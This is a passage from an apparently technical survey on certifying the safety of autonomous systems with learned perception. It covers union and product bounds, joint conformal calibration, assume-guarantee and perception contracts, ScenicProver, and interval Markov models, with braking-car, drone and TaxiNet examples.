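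Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, apply scenario optimization to a simulated drone race with 12 state dimensions. They bound how far runs from nearby starting states can drift apart, with a separate bound for each time step. Each bound has risk ε, and the paper claims the same ε for the whole horizon. That does not follow, because the certificate needs all the bounds to hold at once. Scenario theory offers a simple correction, which is to treat the bounds as a single problem with one variable per time step. The paper's sample-size rule is

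N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, it gives 1,582 samples for one variable and 11,382 for 50 time steps.

During the race, the method also looks for extra safe states around the edge of the certified set. It samples starting states from a ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball and tries again with fresh samples, up to M times. Smith and colleagues count only the last round as verification and leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. Replacing β with β/M in each round would correct for the retries within one search, and for M = 10 it would add only about 460 samples per round.

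## Combining several calibrated components

Suppose a car has three learned components instead of the braking car's one. A detector locates a pedestrian, a state estimator reports the car's own speed, and a motion predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path over the next two seconds. A verifier has proved that the car never hits the pedestrian if, throughout the run, the detector's error is at most b₁, the estimator's at most b₂ and the predictor's at most b₃. By the joining theorem, the probability that the run is unsafe is at most the probability that at least one of these bounds fails. Calibrating each component separately gives failure probabilities δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, but these do not determine the probability that at least one bound fails.

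If the components form a chain and the controller uses only the final forecast, a single bound on that forecast's error is enough. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for vehicles that park using camera images. One network predicts compressed representations of future images and another converts them into the vehicle's motion, but the calibration covers only the error in the final motion. Separate bounds are necessary when the proof uses each component's output on its own, or when the components are already calibrated.

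### Adding the failure probabilities

The union bound gives

P(at least one bound fails) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

Three bounds that each hold with probability 0.99 all hold together with probability at least 0.97, by the union bound. The same rule was used earlier to combine bounds for different time steps.

Each component can have its own calibration data, even if different teams recorded it in different years, as long as the calibration runs are exchangeable with the component's runs in the assembled car. If developers calibrate the predictor on the pedestrian's true positions, the resulting bound therefore does not apply when the predictor receives positions from the detector.

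To reach 99 per cent in total with equal shares, each of the three components gets δ = 1/300, and the rank formula requires at least 299 runs per component. If one component gets half the budget instead, it needs only 199 runs, but the other two need 399 each if they share the rest equally.

The union bound adds the failure probabilities of the individual bounds, so it counts a run once for every bound that fails in it. If fog causes all three bounds to fail in the same 1 per cent of runs, the sum is 3 per cent, although only 1 per cent of runs contain a failure. Shared causes therefore make the union bound loose, but they can't make it invalid, because the sum counts every failing run at least once.

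Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured the overlap between the stages' failures in a system where language models first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Each stage was allowed a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, so the union bound was 10 per cent. Across two data sets and six models, the average failure rate was 7.3 per cent.

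On one data set, the stages' failures were almost uncorrelated and the combined failure rate averaged 9.7 per cent, close to the 9.75 per cent expected from independent failures. On the other, the correlation averaged 0.58 and the rate was 4.8 per cent. Overlapping failures explain only part of that reduction. If each stage had failed as often as allowed, a correlation of 0.58 would have given a rate of about 7.0 per cent, so the stages must also have failed less often than allowed.

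It isn't always obvious which probabilities belong in the sum. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, calibrate three parts of a robot that plans from images:

- A learned model predicts how the robot's internal representation of the scene will change. Its error bound has a failure probability of δ/T per step, which adds up to δ over T steps.
- A classifier recognises states that violate a constraint. Its threshold lets at most a share δ of violating images pass as safe, so a complete claim needs another term for this. The share refers to a single randomly drawn image, whereas a run contains many, and the planner favours those that the classifier accepts.
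- A calibrated region marks the states that resemble the training data. The planner checks by computation that its reachable sets stay inside this region. The calibration level only determines the region's size, so it doesn't add a failure probability.

### Multiplying the success probabilities

The product rule states that

P(all three bounds hold) ≥ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃).

Like the union bound, it lets each component have its own calibration data, but it restricts how failures may depend on one another. Independence is sufficient, but Li gives a weaker condition, that each bound fails with probability at most its δ among the runs in which all the earlier bounds held. Ordinary conformal calibration doesn't establish this weaker condition, because its guarantee averages over all runs.

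Suppose the detector's bound fails only at night, the estimator's only on ice in daylight, and the predictor's only in summer crowds at midday. If each bound fails in 10 per cent of runs, all three hold in 70 per cent of runs because the failures never overlap, but the product rule gives 72.9 per cent.

The product rule also gains little over the union bound when the failure probabilities are small. For three bounds at 99 per cent, it gives 97.03 per cent, compared with 97 per cent from the union bound. The gain becomes substantial only with many components. For 100 components at 99 per cent, the union bound gives a guarantee of zero and the product rule gives 36.6 per cent.

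Engineers often choose sensors that fail in different conditions so that one works when another doesn't. This suits a redundant pair, which fails only when both sensors fail, but it is the worst case for a proof that needs every bound to hold. Li illustrates the contrast with two components that each fail 5 per cent of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.30, a system that needs both components fails in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 9.75 per cent under independence. A system that needs only one of them fails in 1.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.25 per cent under independence.

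The product rule can understate the probability of failure even when every pair of components is positively correlated. Li constructs three failures that each have probability 0.5, with a correlation of 0.08 between every pair. At least one failure occurs with probability 0.96, compared with 0.875 if the failures were independent. A second construction with the same individual probabilities and correlations gives 0.73. The product rule holds under a stronger condition called association, but testing for it requires data on how all the failures occur together.

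Using components from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent failures either. Li tested this on the data set with correlated failures by assigning the two stages to different language models. The correlation was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or two different models did. It fell to 0.01 when Li shuffled the second stage's results so that they no longer matched the first stage's inputs. The failures coincided because some inputs were hard for every model. Fog could similarly cause a detector and a predictor to fail together, even if different suppliers built them.

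### One score for all the components

Joint calibration replaces the three separate scores with one. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the largest errors of the three components in a run, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be fixed scales that represent typical sizes of those errors. The score is

R = the largest of e₁/s₁, e₂/s₂ and e₃/s₃.

If q is the calibrated bound on R, then with probability at least 1 − δ every error satisfies eₖ ≤ q × sₖ. This is the same argument that gave a single score for all the steps of a run. It allows any dependence between the components, because each recorded run contains the errors that occurred together. A finite bound at δ = 0.01 needs only 99 runs, however many components there are.

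For example, suppose the scales are 0.5 m for the detector, 0.2 m/s for the estimator and 1.5 m for the predictor. A run with errors of 0.6 m, 0.1 m/s and 2.4 m has ratios of 1.2, 0.5 and 1.6, so its score is 1.6. If q is 2, the bounds are 1 m, 0.4 m/s and 3 m.

Dividing by the scales makes errors in different units comparable. If one scale is much too small, that component determines nearly every score, which raises q and makes the other bounds needlessly wide. The scales must come from data other than the calibration runs, for the same reason that the time weights had to earlier. Kim and colleagues take theirs from errors on the training data, with a separate scale for each position or heading coordinate at each future step.

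If the engineer does the proof first, its tolerances can serve as the scales. The score then exceeds 1 exactly when some error exceeds its tolerance, so calibration only requires counting the runs where this happens. A joint score may still give one component a wider bound than separate calibration would, and the engineer has to check that the proof succeeds with all the resulting bounds.

In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) compares the methods on a three-stage system that finds names in text, links them to a knowledge base and classifies them, with a target of 90 per cent joint coverage. Calibrating each stage separately at 90 per cent covered all three stages in 86.5 per cent of cases, although the union bound guarantees only 70 per cent. Giving each stage a third of the failure budget raised joint coverage to 93.4 per cent, and using the joint score raised it to 96.4 per cent.

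These figures do not show that joint calibration gave a tighter bound. A tighter method would have come closer to 90 per cent, and with 1,000 calibration samples and no tied scores, average coverage should in theory be at most 90.1 per cent. Kotte also bases the scores on each network's confidence in its own output, without comparing that output with the correct answer. "Coverage" in this experiment therefore means only that every stage was confident enough, whereas a safety proof needs a score that measures the actual error.

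A joint score also covers only the errors included in it. Kim and colleagues use a second learned component to mark unsafe areas in the current image, but they do not calibrate it. If this component misses an obstacle, the vehicle can hit the obstacle even though its motion stays within the calibrated bounds. They could add a term to the score for how far real obstacles extend beyond the marked area. The complete system, including the uncalibrated component, violated no constraints in 288 parking trials. With 96 trials for each of the three tasks, the 95 per cent upper limit on the violation rate is still about 3.1 per cent per task.

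### Why the components need a shared log

To compute R, the engineer needs the errors of all the components on the same run. A thousand runs for the detector and a different thousand for the predictor yield no joint scores. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) describes calibrating the whole system as a baseline for what other methods should achieve, but notes that collecting system-level data can be expensive or fundamentally difficult.

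Pairing the separate logs at random would not solve the problem because, like Li's shuffling, it would remove any link between the failures. The resulting bound would be valid if the components were independent, but too small if their failures tended to occur in different conditions.

Replacing a component is easier with separate bounds. A new detector needs a new b₁, but the engineer can keep b₂ and b₃ if the other components' inputs stay the same. With a joint score, every recorded R includes the old detector's error, so the engineer has to recompute every R and recalibrate. If the log contains the raw camera images, the engineer can run the new detector on them without any new drives.

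In the example, however, the detector feeds the predictor, so the engineer also has to rerun the predictor on the recorded runs. If the new detector would have made the car brake at different times, the engineer needs new drives under either method, because b₂ and b₃ also describe the old loop.

Suppliers sometimes provide only a record of whether each component stayed within its bound. Li's method is designed for this case. If pₖ is the probability that component k's bound fails and qⱼₖ the probability that the bounds of j and k fail in the same run, then for three components

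P(at least one bound fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − q₁₂ − q₂₃.

Subtracting q₁₃ as well would not give an upper bound. If all three bounds fail in the same 1 per cent of runs, subtracting two overlaps gives the correct 1 per cent, while subtracting all three gives zero.

Estimating an overlap still requires a log of both components on the same runs, and many runs when joint failures are rare. If two bounds fail together once in 1,000 runs, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one joint failure. In Li's experiment, subtracting the overlap gave an average upper limit of 9.9 per cent, barely better than the union bound's 10 per cent. Counting the cases in which at least one stage failed gave 8.6 per cent from the same log. With a much smaller log, that direct count gave 12.4 per cent, worse than the union bound. Li recommends joint calibration whenever the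 raw scores are available.

### When the calibration samples can be unlucky

The sums so far combine marginal guarantees. For calibration-conditional guarantees, Calafiore gives a modular rule in which the risks ε on new runs and the probabilities β of an unlucky calibration sample both add:

With probability at least 1 − (β₁ + β₂ + β₃) over the calibration samples, the probability that a new run breaks at least one bound is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

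The proof applies the union bound twice. The first application shows that all three risk bounds are true except with probability at most β₁ + β₂ + β₃. When they are true, the second bounds the total risk on a new run by the sum of the three risks. Neither step requires independence.

Three components with ε = 1 per cent and β = 5 per cent support a claim that total risk is at most 3 per cent, with 85 per cent confidence. To reach 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer can divide both ε and β by three, which takes at least 1,227 runs per component. A joint score needs 299 runs for the same claim.

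Calafiore also proves a product version, with a risk of 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃) and a confidence of (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃). This version requires the components' errors to be independent both on the new run and in the calibration data. For four bounds with ε = 5.5 per cent each, it lowers the total risk from 22 to 20.3 per cent.

### Dividing a risk budget

The modular rule gives the same total risk however the engineer divides the risk budget, but the division affects what the system can do. Calafiore shows this in a simulation with four prediction steps instead of four components. A simple linear model predicts the output of a slightly nonlinear system, and each step has its own error bound, calibrated on 120 runs. A controller then chooses the largest constant input that keeps every prediction plus its error bound below an output limit.

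The total budget was 22 per cent in all three versions, and confidence in the calibration sample was between 91 and 93 per cent. The table gives averages over 1,000 calibration samples.

| Division of the budget | ε at steps 1 to 4 | Risk of breaking any error bound | Input chosen | Risk of exceeding the output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More risk at later steps | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.74% |
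| Equal | 5.5% each | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| More risk at earlier steps | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Allowing more risk at later steps makes the error bounds smaller there. The output rises over the four steps, so the later bounds matter most for the limit, and shrinking them lets the controller choose a larger input. It also raises the risk of exceeding the limit.

The risk of breaking an error bound was far below 22 per cent in every version, mainly because of the required confidence. Each version excluded six recorded errors in total when setting its four bounds, so by the Beta law the average risks at the four steps add up to 10/121, or 8.3 per cent. The overall risk is lower still, about 6 per cent, because some runs break several bounds at once and the sum counts them more than once.

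A joint score uses the budget more fully. With it, 19 of the 120 runs could exceed the bound, and the binomial formula would still support a risk of at most 22 per cent with 94 per cent confidence. Calafiore tried a joint score based on the largest error over the four steps and found that it gave slightly tighter bounds overall, but with the same width at every step. An engineer with complete runs could divide each step's error by that step's own scale, which would let the widths vary without splitting the budget.

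## Assume-guarantee contracts that mix proofs, tests and assumptions

An error bound for a component usually comes with conditions. A detector's bound may hold only in daylight, and a brake manufacturer may promise a certain deceleration only on dry roads. An assume-guarantee contract states that if a component's inputs and surroundings satisfy the assumption, its outputs satisfy the guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) treats contracts for learned components as documents that state what a component needs and what it should deliver. Engineers still have to supply evidence that each component meets its contract, which can be a proof for one component, tests for another and a supplier's specification for a third.

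### Contracts for the braking car

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car can still stop before the obstacle | The estimate is at most 4 m too high | Tests or calibration |
| Controller | None | Once an estimate is 15 m or less, it commands full braking until the car stops | Proof |
| Brakes | Dry road | Full braking slows the car by 5 m/s² | Manufacturer's specification |

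Composition joins the contracts of connected components. A low enough estimate makes the controller brake, and braking slows the car, so the three contracts together should imply that the car stops before the obstacle on a dry road.

Conjunction joins two contracts for the same component. If one team has shown that the network overestimates by at most 3 m in daylight and another has shown that it overestimates by at most 4 m at night, the conjunction covers both conditions, each with its own limit.

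Refinement lets an engineer replace a contract with a weaker one. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much, so the day-and-night contract refines the perception contract in the table. Every run that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one, so a probability established for the stronger contract carries over to the weaker one.

A run also satisfies a contract if the assumption is false, whatever the component does. The guarantee can therefore fail often when the assumption holds, even if nearly all runs satisfy the contract. For example, if 99 per cent of runs satisfy a contract that assumes snow, but it snows in only 2 per cent of runs, the guarantee could fail in half of the snowy runs.

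### Circular reasoning in a feedback loop

The perception contract in the table assumes that the car can still stop. This is a natural condition if test drivers always intervened before stopping became impossible, because nobody then knows how the network behaves closer to an obstacle. But the car remains able to stop only if the estimates are accurate, and the estimates are known to be accurate only while the car can still stop. This reasoning is circular, so it does not rule out that both conditions are false.

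Induction over time removes the circle. Call a state recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is greater than the car's stopping distance.

1. The car starts in a recoverable state, since it is 40 m away and needs 10 m to stop.
2. If the state at some step is recoverable, the perception contract applies, so the estimate at that step is at most 4 m too high.
3. The next state is then recoverable too. If the car is braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. If it isn't, the estimate was above 15 m, so the true distance was above 11 m, and it is still above 10 m after the car travels another metre.

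Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that every state in the run is recoverable. The argument works because an estimate depends on the current state but affects only later ones. It would fail if two components each needed the other's output within the same time step.

The contracts must also apply step by step. Suppose an engineer instead writes them for whole runs, as "if every state is recoverable, every estimate is accurate" and "if every estimate is accurate, every state is recoverable". A run in which the network overestimates by 10 m and the car crashes satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false. Every tested run could therefore satisfy both contracts even though some end in a crash.

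The induction gives a weaker result when the perception guarantee holds only with some probability. Suppose that, in any recoverable state and whatever happened earlier in the run, the next estimate is more than 4 m too high with probability at most 0.1 per cent. The car makes 30 estimates between 40 m and 11 m, so by the union bound the probability that at least one is more than 4 m too high is at most 3 per cent. After the first such estimate, the car may reach states where the contract guarantees nothing, so the proof cannot rely on later estimates to correct the error.

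The condition "in any recoverable state" is also hard to establish. Testing on a random set of images measures the network's average performance on those images, but the controller may steer the car into the states where the network performs worst. Calibrating on complete runs under the same controller, as described earlier, avoids this problem because the resulting bound doesn't depend on the car staying in familiar states.

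### Deriving the perception contract from the rest of the system

The 4 m limit is stricter than the induction requires, since many large overestimates do no harm. If the car is not already braking, the proof needs only the one estimate made between 10 m and 11 m from the obstacle to be 15 m or less.

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) derive such conditions from an invariant, a set of states that the system provably never leaves when perception is perfect. A perception contract is a formula that relates the true value to the estimate. Whenever the system is inside the invariant and the formula holds, acting on the estimate must keep the system there. A lane-keeping car can therefore tolerate larger errors in the middle of its lane than near the edge. They prove by induction that the system is safe if the network satisfies the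 contract in every reachable state.

Their tool finds the formula automatically, starting from images with known true values. A decision-tree learner proposes a formula that includes the harmless estimates. A solver then searches for a true value and an estimate that satisfy the formula but take the system out of the invariant. If it finds such a pair, the learner proposes a new formula using it as a counterexample. For a simulated lane-keeping car, they divided the states into 40 regions and used 24,144 images. In the version where speed could vary and the formulas could use both true and estimated values, the tool found a contract for every region.

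That result required a looser invariant. Under the original, the car always had to move closer to the centre of its lane, but near the centre even a tiny error can put it on the wrong side of the line. Some of the proofs are also incomplete. Rounding sometimes made the solver return false counterexamples, and when it returned no genuine ones, the experimenters accepted the contract without strictly proving it.

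Having a contract for a region doesn't show that the network satisfies it. In 10 of the 40 regions, some training images led to unsafe actions, and the contracts there covered only the images that didn't. Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a network satisfies its contract on all real images, so they propose testing instead. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) builds the uncertainty into the contract by learning a set that contains the true value with high probability.

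*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract on a perception network's errors in reverse, to work out which true states could have produced an estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. If the network overestimates distance by at most 4 m, for example, a reading of 18 m could mean that the obstacle is only 14 m away. In tests on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had previously ended in safety violations, the correction prevented 33 of the violations. The paper links the other 12 to network errors outside the learned sets, which the data had not fully captured.

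### Finding the weakest assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the assumption without first choosing an invariant. They split the system into M₁ (the controller and dynamics) and M₂ (the camera and network). If M₁ is safe under assumption A and M₂ satisfies A, the whole system is safe.

To find A, the method models M₁ as a finite-state machine and lets the network output anything. The algorithm marks the unsafe states and works backwards to find the points where a wrong estimate makes safety impossible to guarantee. It then removes the estimates that lead to those points. The remaining behavior defines the weakest assumption, which a given perception component satisfies if and only if the system is safe with that component.

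They applied the method to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. Position and heading are each divided into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is far to one side and turned sharply in the same direction, three of the nine are safe, namely the correct one and two wrong ones that lead the controller to give the same steering command.

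The assumptions can be much smaller than the models they come from. With 101 position ranges, M₁ had 92,709 states, while the assumption had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

Since nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues check it with a monitor while the aircraft is moving. The monitor doesn't have access to the true position, so they compute a stricter assumption about the network's position estimates alone. They can do this because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and the estimates determine its commands, which determine where it moves. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could therefore make the monitor wrong. The monitor may also stop the aircraft too often to be useful. In their analysis, the probability that it detects a violation approached 1 as the taxiing distance grew, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

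### How ScenicProver combines evidence

The methods above help engineers write contracts, but they don't calculate a probability for the system from several kinds of evidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that does. It is built on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes such as traffic in different weather. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the share of runs that satisfy a contract, together with a confidence c that the bound is correct:

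- For a test, the tool simulates a fixed number of random runs, counts those that satisfy the contract and calculates p with the Clopper–Pearson formula. The bound applies only to the simulated system.
- For a proof, p is 1. The user writes the proof in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check.
- For an assumption, the user enters p and c and gives a reason, such as a manufacturer's specification.

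A calibration-conditional bound would fit the same format, with p = 1 − ε and c = 1 − β, but a marginal conformal bound would have no value for c because it doesn't include a separate confidence level for the calibration sample.

When the tool composes or conjoins two contracts, it gives the result a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂.

The risks of failure add, as in Calafiore's modular rule, but here the confidences multiply. So if two contracts each hold with at least 99 per cent probability, at 99.9 per cent confidence, then both hold together with at least 98 per cent probability, at about 99.8 per cent confidence.

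The tool's rule allows failures of the two contracts to depend on each other, but it requires independent evidence for each, which the tool doesn't always have because it can test several contracts on the same simulated runs. Assuming independence makes little difference at high confidence. Without that assumption, the union bound gives a confidence of c₁ + c₂ − 1, or 99.8 per cent in the example, compared with 99.8001 per cent from multiplying c₁ and c₂.

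ScenicProver saves simulation time with an operation called weak merge. Suppose a user has proved that a component works in good conditions and wants to test it in all others. The tool draws random scenes as usual, but counts those with good conditions as passes and simulates only the rest. It then calculates p from the combined count.

### The braking and drone studies

In the braking study, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It estimates the distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate to 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser is guaranteed to be equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two readings are accurate, so the median is too. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, and also proved that the controller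 brakes when necessary. They assumed that the brakes work as specified in 99 per cent of runs.

In the drone study, a simulated quadcopter flies along a wall in the wind and must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and one from a camera combined with motion sensors. The study assumes that both estimates and the drone's response to commands stay within fixed error limits when reception is good and the wind is light enough.

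Vin and colleagues ran each study for 8 hours with weak merge and 8 hours without it. The table leaves out the braking runs that the tool rejected.

| Study | Method | Simulated runs | Passes without simulation | Failures | Lower bound on safety | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Baseline | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking | Weak merge | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
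| Drone | Baseline | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone | Weak merge | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

Both studies simulate sensors by adding random errors to the true distance or position, and neither contains a neural network that processes images. The results therefore demonstrate the method for combining evidence but provide little information about learned perception.

In the braking example, the baseline and weak merge test the same contract, which requires the median distance to stay within 0.1 m of the truth, but the failure rate was 6.1 per cent for the baseline and 3.6 per cent for weak merge. The difference is too large to be chance. The two rates would agree if about 7.5 per cent of the runs that weak merge counted as automatic passes had actually failed. Either the simulated sensors break the guarantees that the proof relies on, or the two tests differed in some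 other way.

If the guarantees held, the baseline should also have had a failure rate of about 3.6 per cent. With the same number of runs, its lower bound would then have been about 94.4 per cent, and weak merge would have gained only about 0.2 percentage points instead of 3.

The braking baseline also doesn't directly test the whole car. It counts a run as a failure whenever the distance error exceeds 0.1 m, and subtracts another percentage point for the brakes. Many of the runs it counts as failures may still have kept the car more than 5 m from the one in front. Counting only the runs that broke the 5 m limit might have given a better bound than either method.

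The drone results are consistent with each other. Both methods simulated about the same number of flights and found no failures. The gain came from the 1,980 passes that weak merge added from the 53 per cent of scenes covered by the assumed guarantees, which reduced the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. When there are no failures, excluding a share s of scenes in this way multiplies that limit by about 1 − s, so a tenfold improvement would require guarantees that cover 90 per cent of scenes.

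The improvement also depends on treating the three assumed guarantees in the drone study as certain. If each failed in 0.13 per cent of the flights it was supposed to cover, the advantage over the baseline could disappear. Testing would require more than 5,000 flights without a failure to show, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that one guarantee fails no more often than that, which is over twice the number of simulations that all three guarantees together saved.

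## Verifying with error probabilities instead of one error bound

A proof based on a single error bound does not cover a run in which even one error exceeds the bound, although the next estimate may correct that error. The bound also does not show how often errors of each size occur.

Suppose the braking car's network misses the obstacle in 10 per cent of frames, independently, and reports the exact distance in the rest. The car makes 30 estimates between 40 m and 11 m from the obstacle, so 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent, of runs contain at least one miss. A safety claim that requires every error to stay within 4 m therefore covers only 4 per cent of runs. But the car hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in all five frames from 15 m to 11 m, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Calculating this collision probability requires knowing how likely each error is in each situation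 and what the system does next.

### A model with uncertain probabilities

A Markov chain is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. A Markov decision process adds choices. When the controller is fixed, these choices stand for whatever the model leaves open, such as the car's exact position within a 1 m range. An interval Markov decision process gives only a lower and an upper limit for each probability.

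*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a game against an adversary who picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. A model checker, a program that tests a model against a specification, computes the probability of failure against this adversary.

For example, suppose one car follows another, and the model takes one step per second. The network is either tracking the car in front or has lost it, and a collision can happen only while the network has lost the car.

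| Current state | Next: tracking | Next: lost | Next: collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.90–0.98 | 0.02–0.10 | 0 |
| Lost | 0.60–0.80 | 0.15–0.40 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Collided | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suilen and colleagues' algorithm finds the worst case by first setting the probability of every next state to its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and raising each one to its upper limit before moving to the next, until none is left. From "lost", the lower limits add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24. Adding 0.04 to collision brings it to its upper limit of 0.05. The other 0.20 is added to staying lost, which rises to 0.35, and tracking stays at 0.60. From "tracking", the worst case is a 0.10 probability of losing the car in front.

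The model checker then works backwards from the end of the run:

1. With one second left, the probability of a collision is 0.05 from "lost" and 0 from "tracking".
2. With two seconds left, it is 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0675 from "lost" and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 from "tracking".
3. With three seconds left, it is 0.10 × 0.0675 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.01125 from "tracking".

A car that starts out tracking therefore collides within three seconds with probability at most 1.1 per cent. A loss of tracking in the third second comes too late to cause a collision in that time. But a proof that assumed no loss of tracking in the first two seconds might cover only 0.9² = 81 per cent of runs, which would raise the bound on the collision probability to 19 per cent.

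### Getting the intervals from data

To get the intervals, an engineer counts how often each outcome follows each state and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for each probability. All the intervals must hold at once, so *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the union bound to divide the allowed probability of error among the intervals. This gives a calibration-conditional guarantee whose ε is the risk that the model checker computes.

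An outcome that never occurred in the data also needs an interval, which starts at zero. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), the backward calculation can handle such intervals when it computes the probability of reaching a given state. They cause problems for some other questions, because the adversary can delete a transition by setting its probability to zero, which changes which states the system can reach.

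The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because the adversary chooses separately for every state. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a drone flying between obstacles. Wind might push the drone into an obstacle on the left or one on the right but is unlikely to do both, yet using separate intervals for each state allows both.

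### Automatic braking with an object detector

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model for a car that uses a network to detect an obstacle. The car brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its speed and distance, and doesn't brake if the network detects nothing. A run is safe if the car always stays more than 5 m from the obstacle.

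They divide the distance into bins and calculate an interval for the detection probability in each. This interval covers only the average over the bin, but a car may pass through the part where detection is worst. So they fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measure how much the curve changes within the bin, and widen the interval by that amount at each end.

Their first test used a synthetic detector with a known detection probability of 0.18 at 50 m, 0.50 at 35 m and 0.95 at 5 m. Between 30 and 35 m, the probability varies from 0.50 to 0.62. Even with unlimited data, widening the average of 0.56 by 0.12 on each side gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.68, twice as wide as necessary. With 1 m bins, the widening is only about 0.025, but each bin has less data.

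The second test used the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. To estimate the true risk, they ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, so the collision probability was between 62 and 70 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

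The full method's range of safety probabilities contained the measured value for every bin width in both tests. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for small bins. The range from an earlier method that used the observed detection rates without intervals never contained the measured value in CARLA. However, the full method's ranges were very wide for large bins. The car also crashed in two runs out of three, so the results show that the limits were correct but not that the method could certify a safe car.

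The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests and leave the theory to future work. The Clopper–Pearson formula also assumes that frames are independent. If the frames were spread evenly over the approach, a 5 m bin would contain about 4,300 frames from only 500 approaches. If frames from the same approach nearly always agree, the interval should be about three times as wide as the formula gives.

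### Guiding an aircraft along a taxiway

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the previous section, which is part of an experimental Boeing system. They divide the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three. They run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it confuses one range with another. The table shows the counts for heading.

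| True heading | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

A proof that required the correct range at every step would cover hardly any runs with this network. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities in a Markov chain, together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A query over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

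They also add a run-time check, a set of rules that predict large errors from the network's internal activations. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after M failures in a row it hands control to the pilot. The check accepted 82.1 per cent of the images and reduced the probability of both kinds of failure.

The model gives a very small probability of handing over, but it treats each new image as an independent draw. On that assumption, three failures in a row have probability 0.179³, or about 0.6 per cent. Images taken moments apart show the same taxiway in the same light, so if one fails, the next probably will too.

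Observed frequencies do not account for sampling error, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

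They call the analysis "average-case" because it holds only for the mix of conditions in the images. In slides titled *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu suggests that when the data aren't representative, the engineer instead treat the network's error probabilities as unknowns and derive them from an analysis of the whole system, much as the braking proof produced a tolerance before anyone looked at data.

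### Checking whether a new environment fits the model

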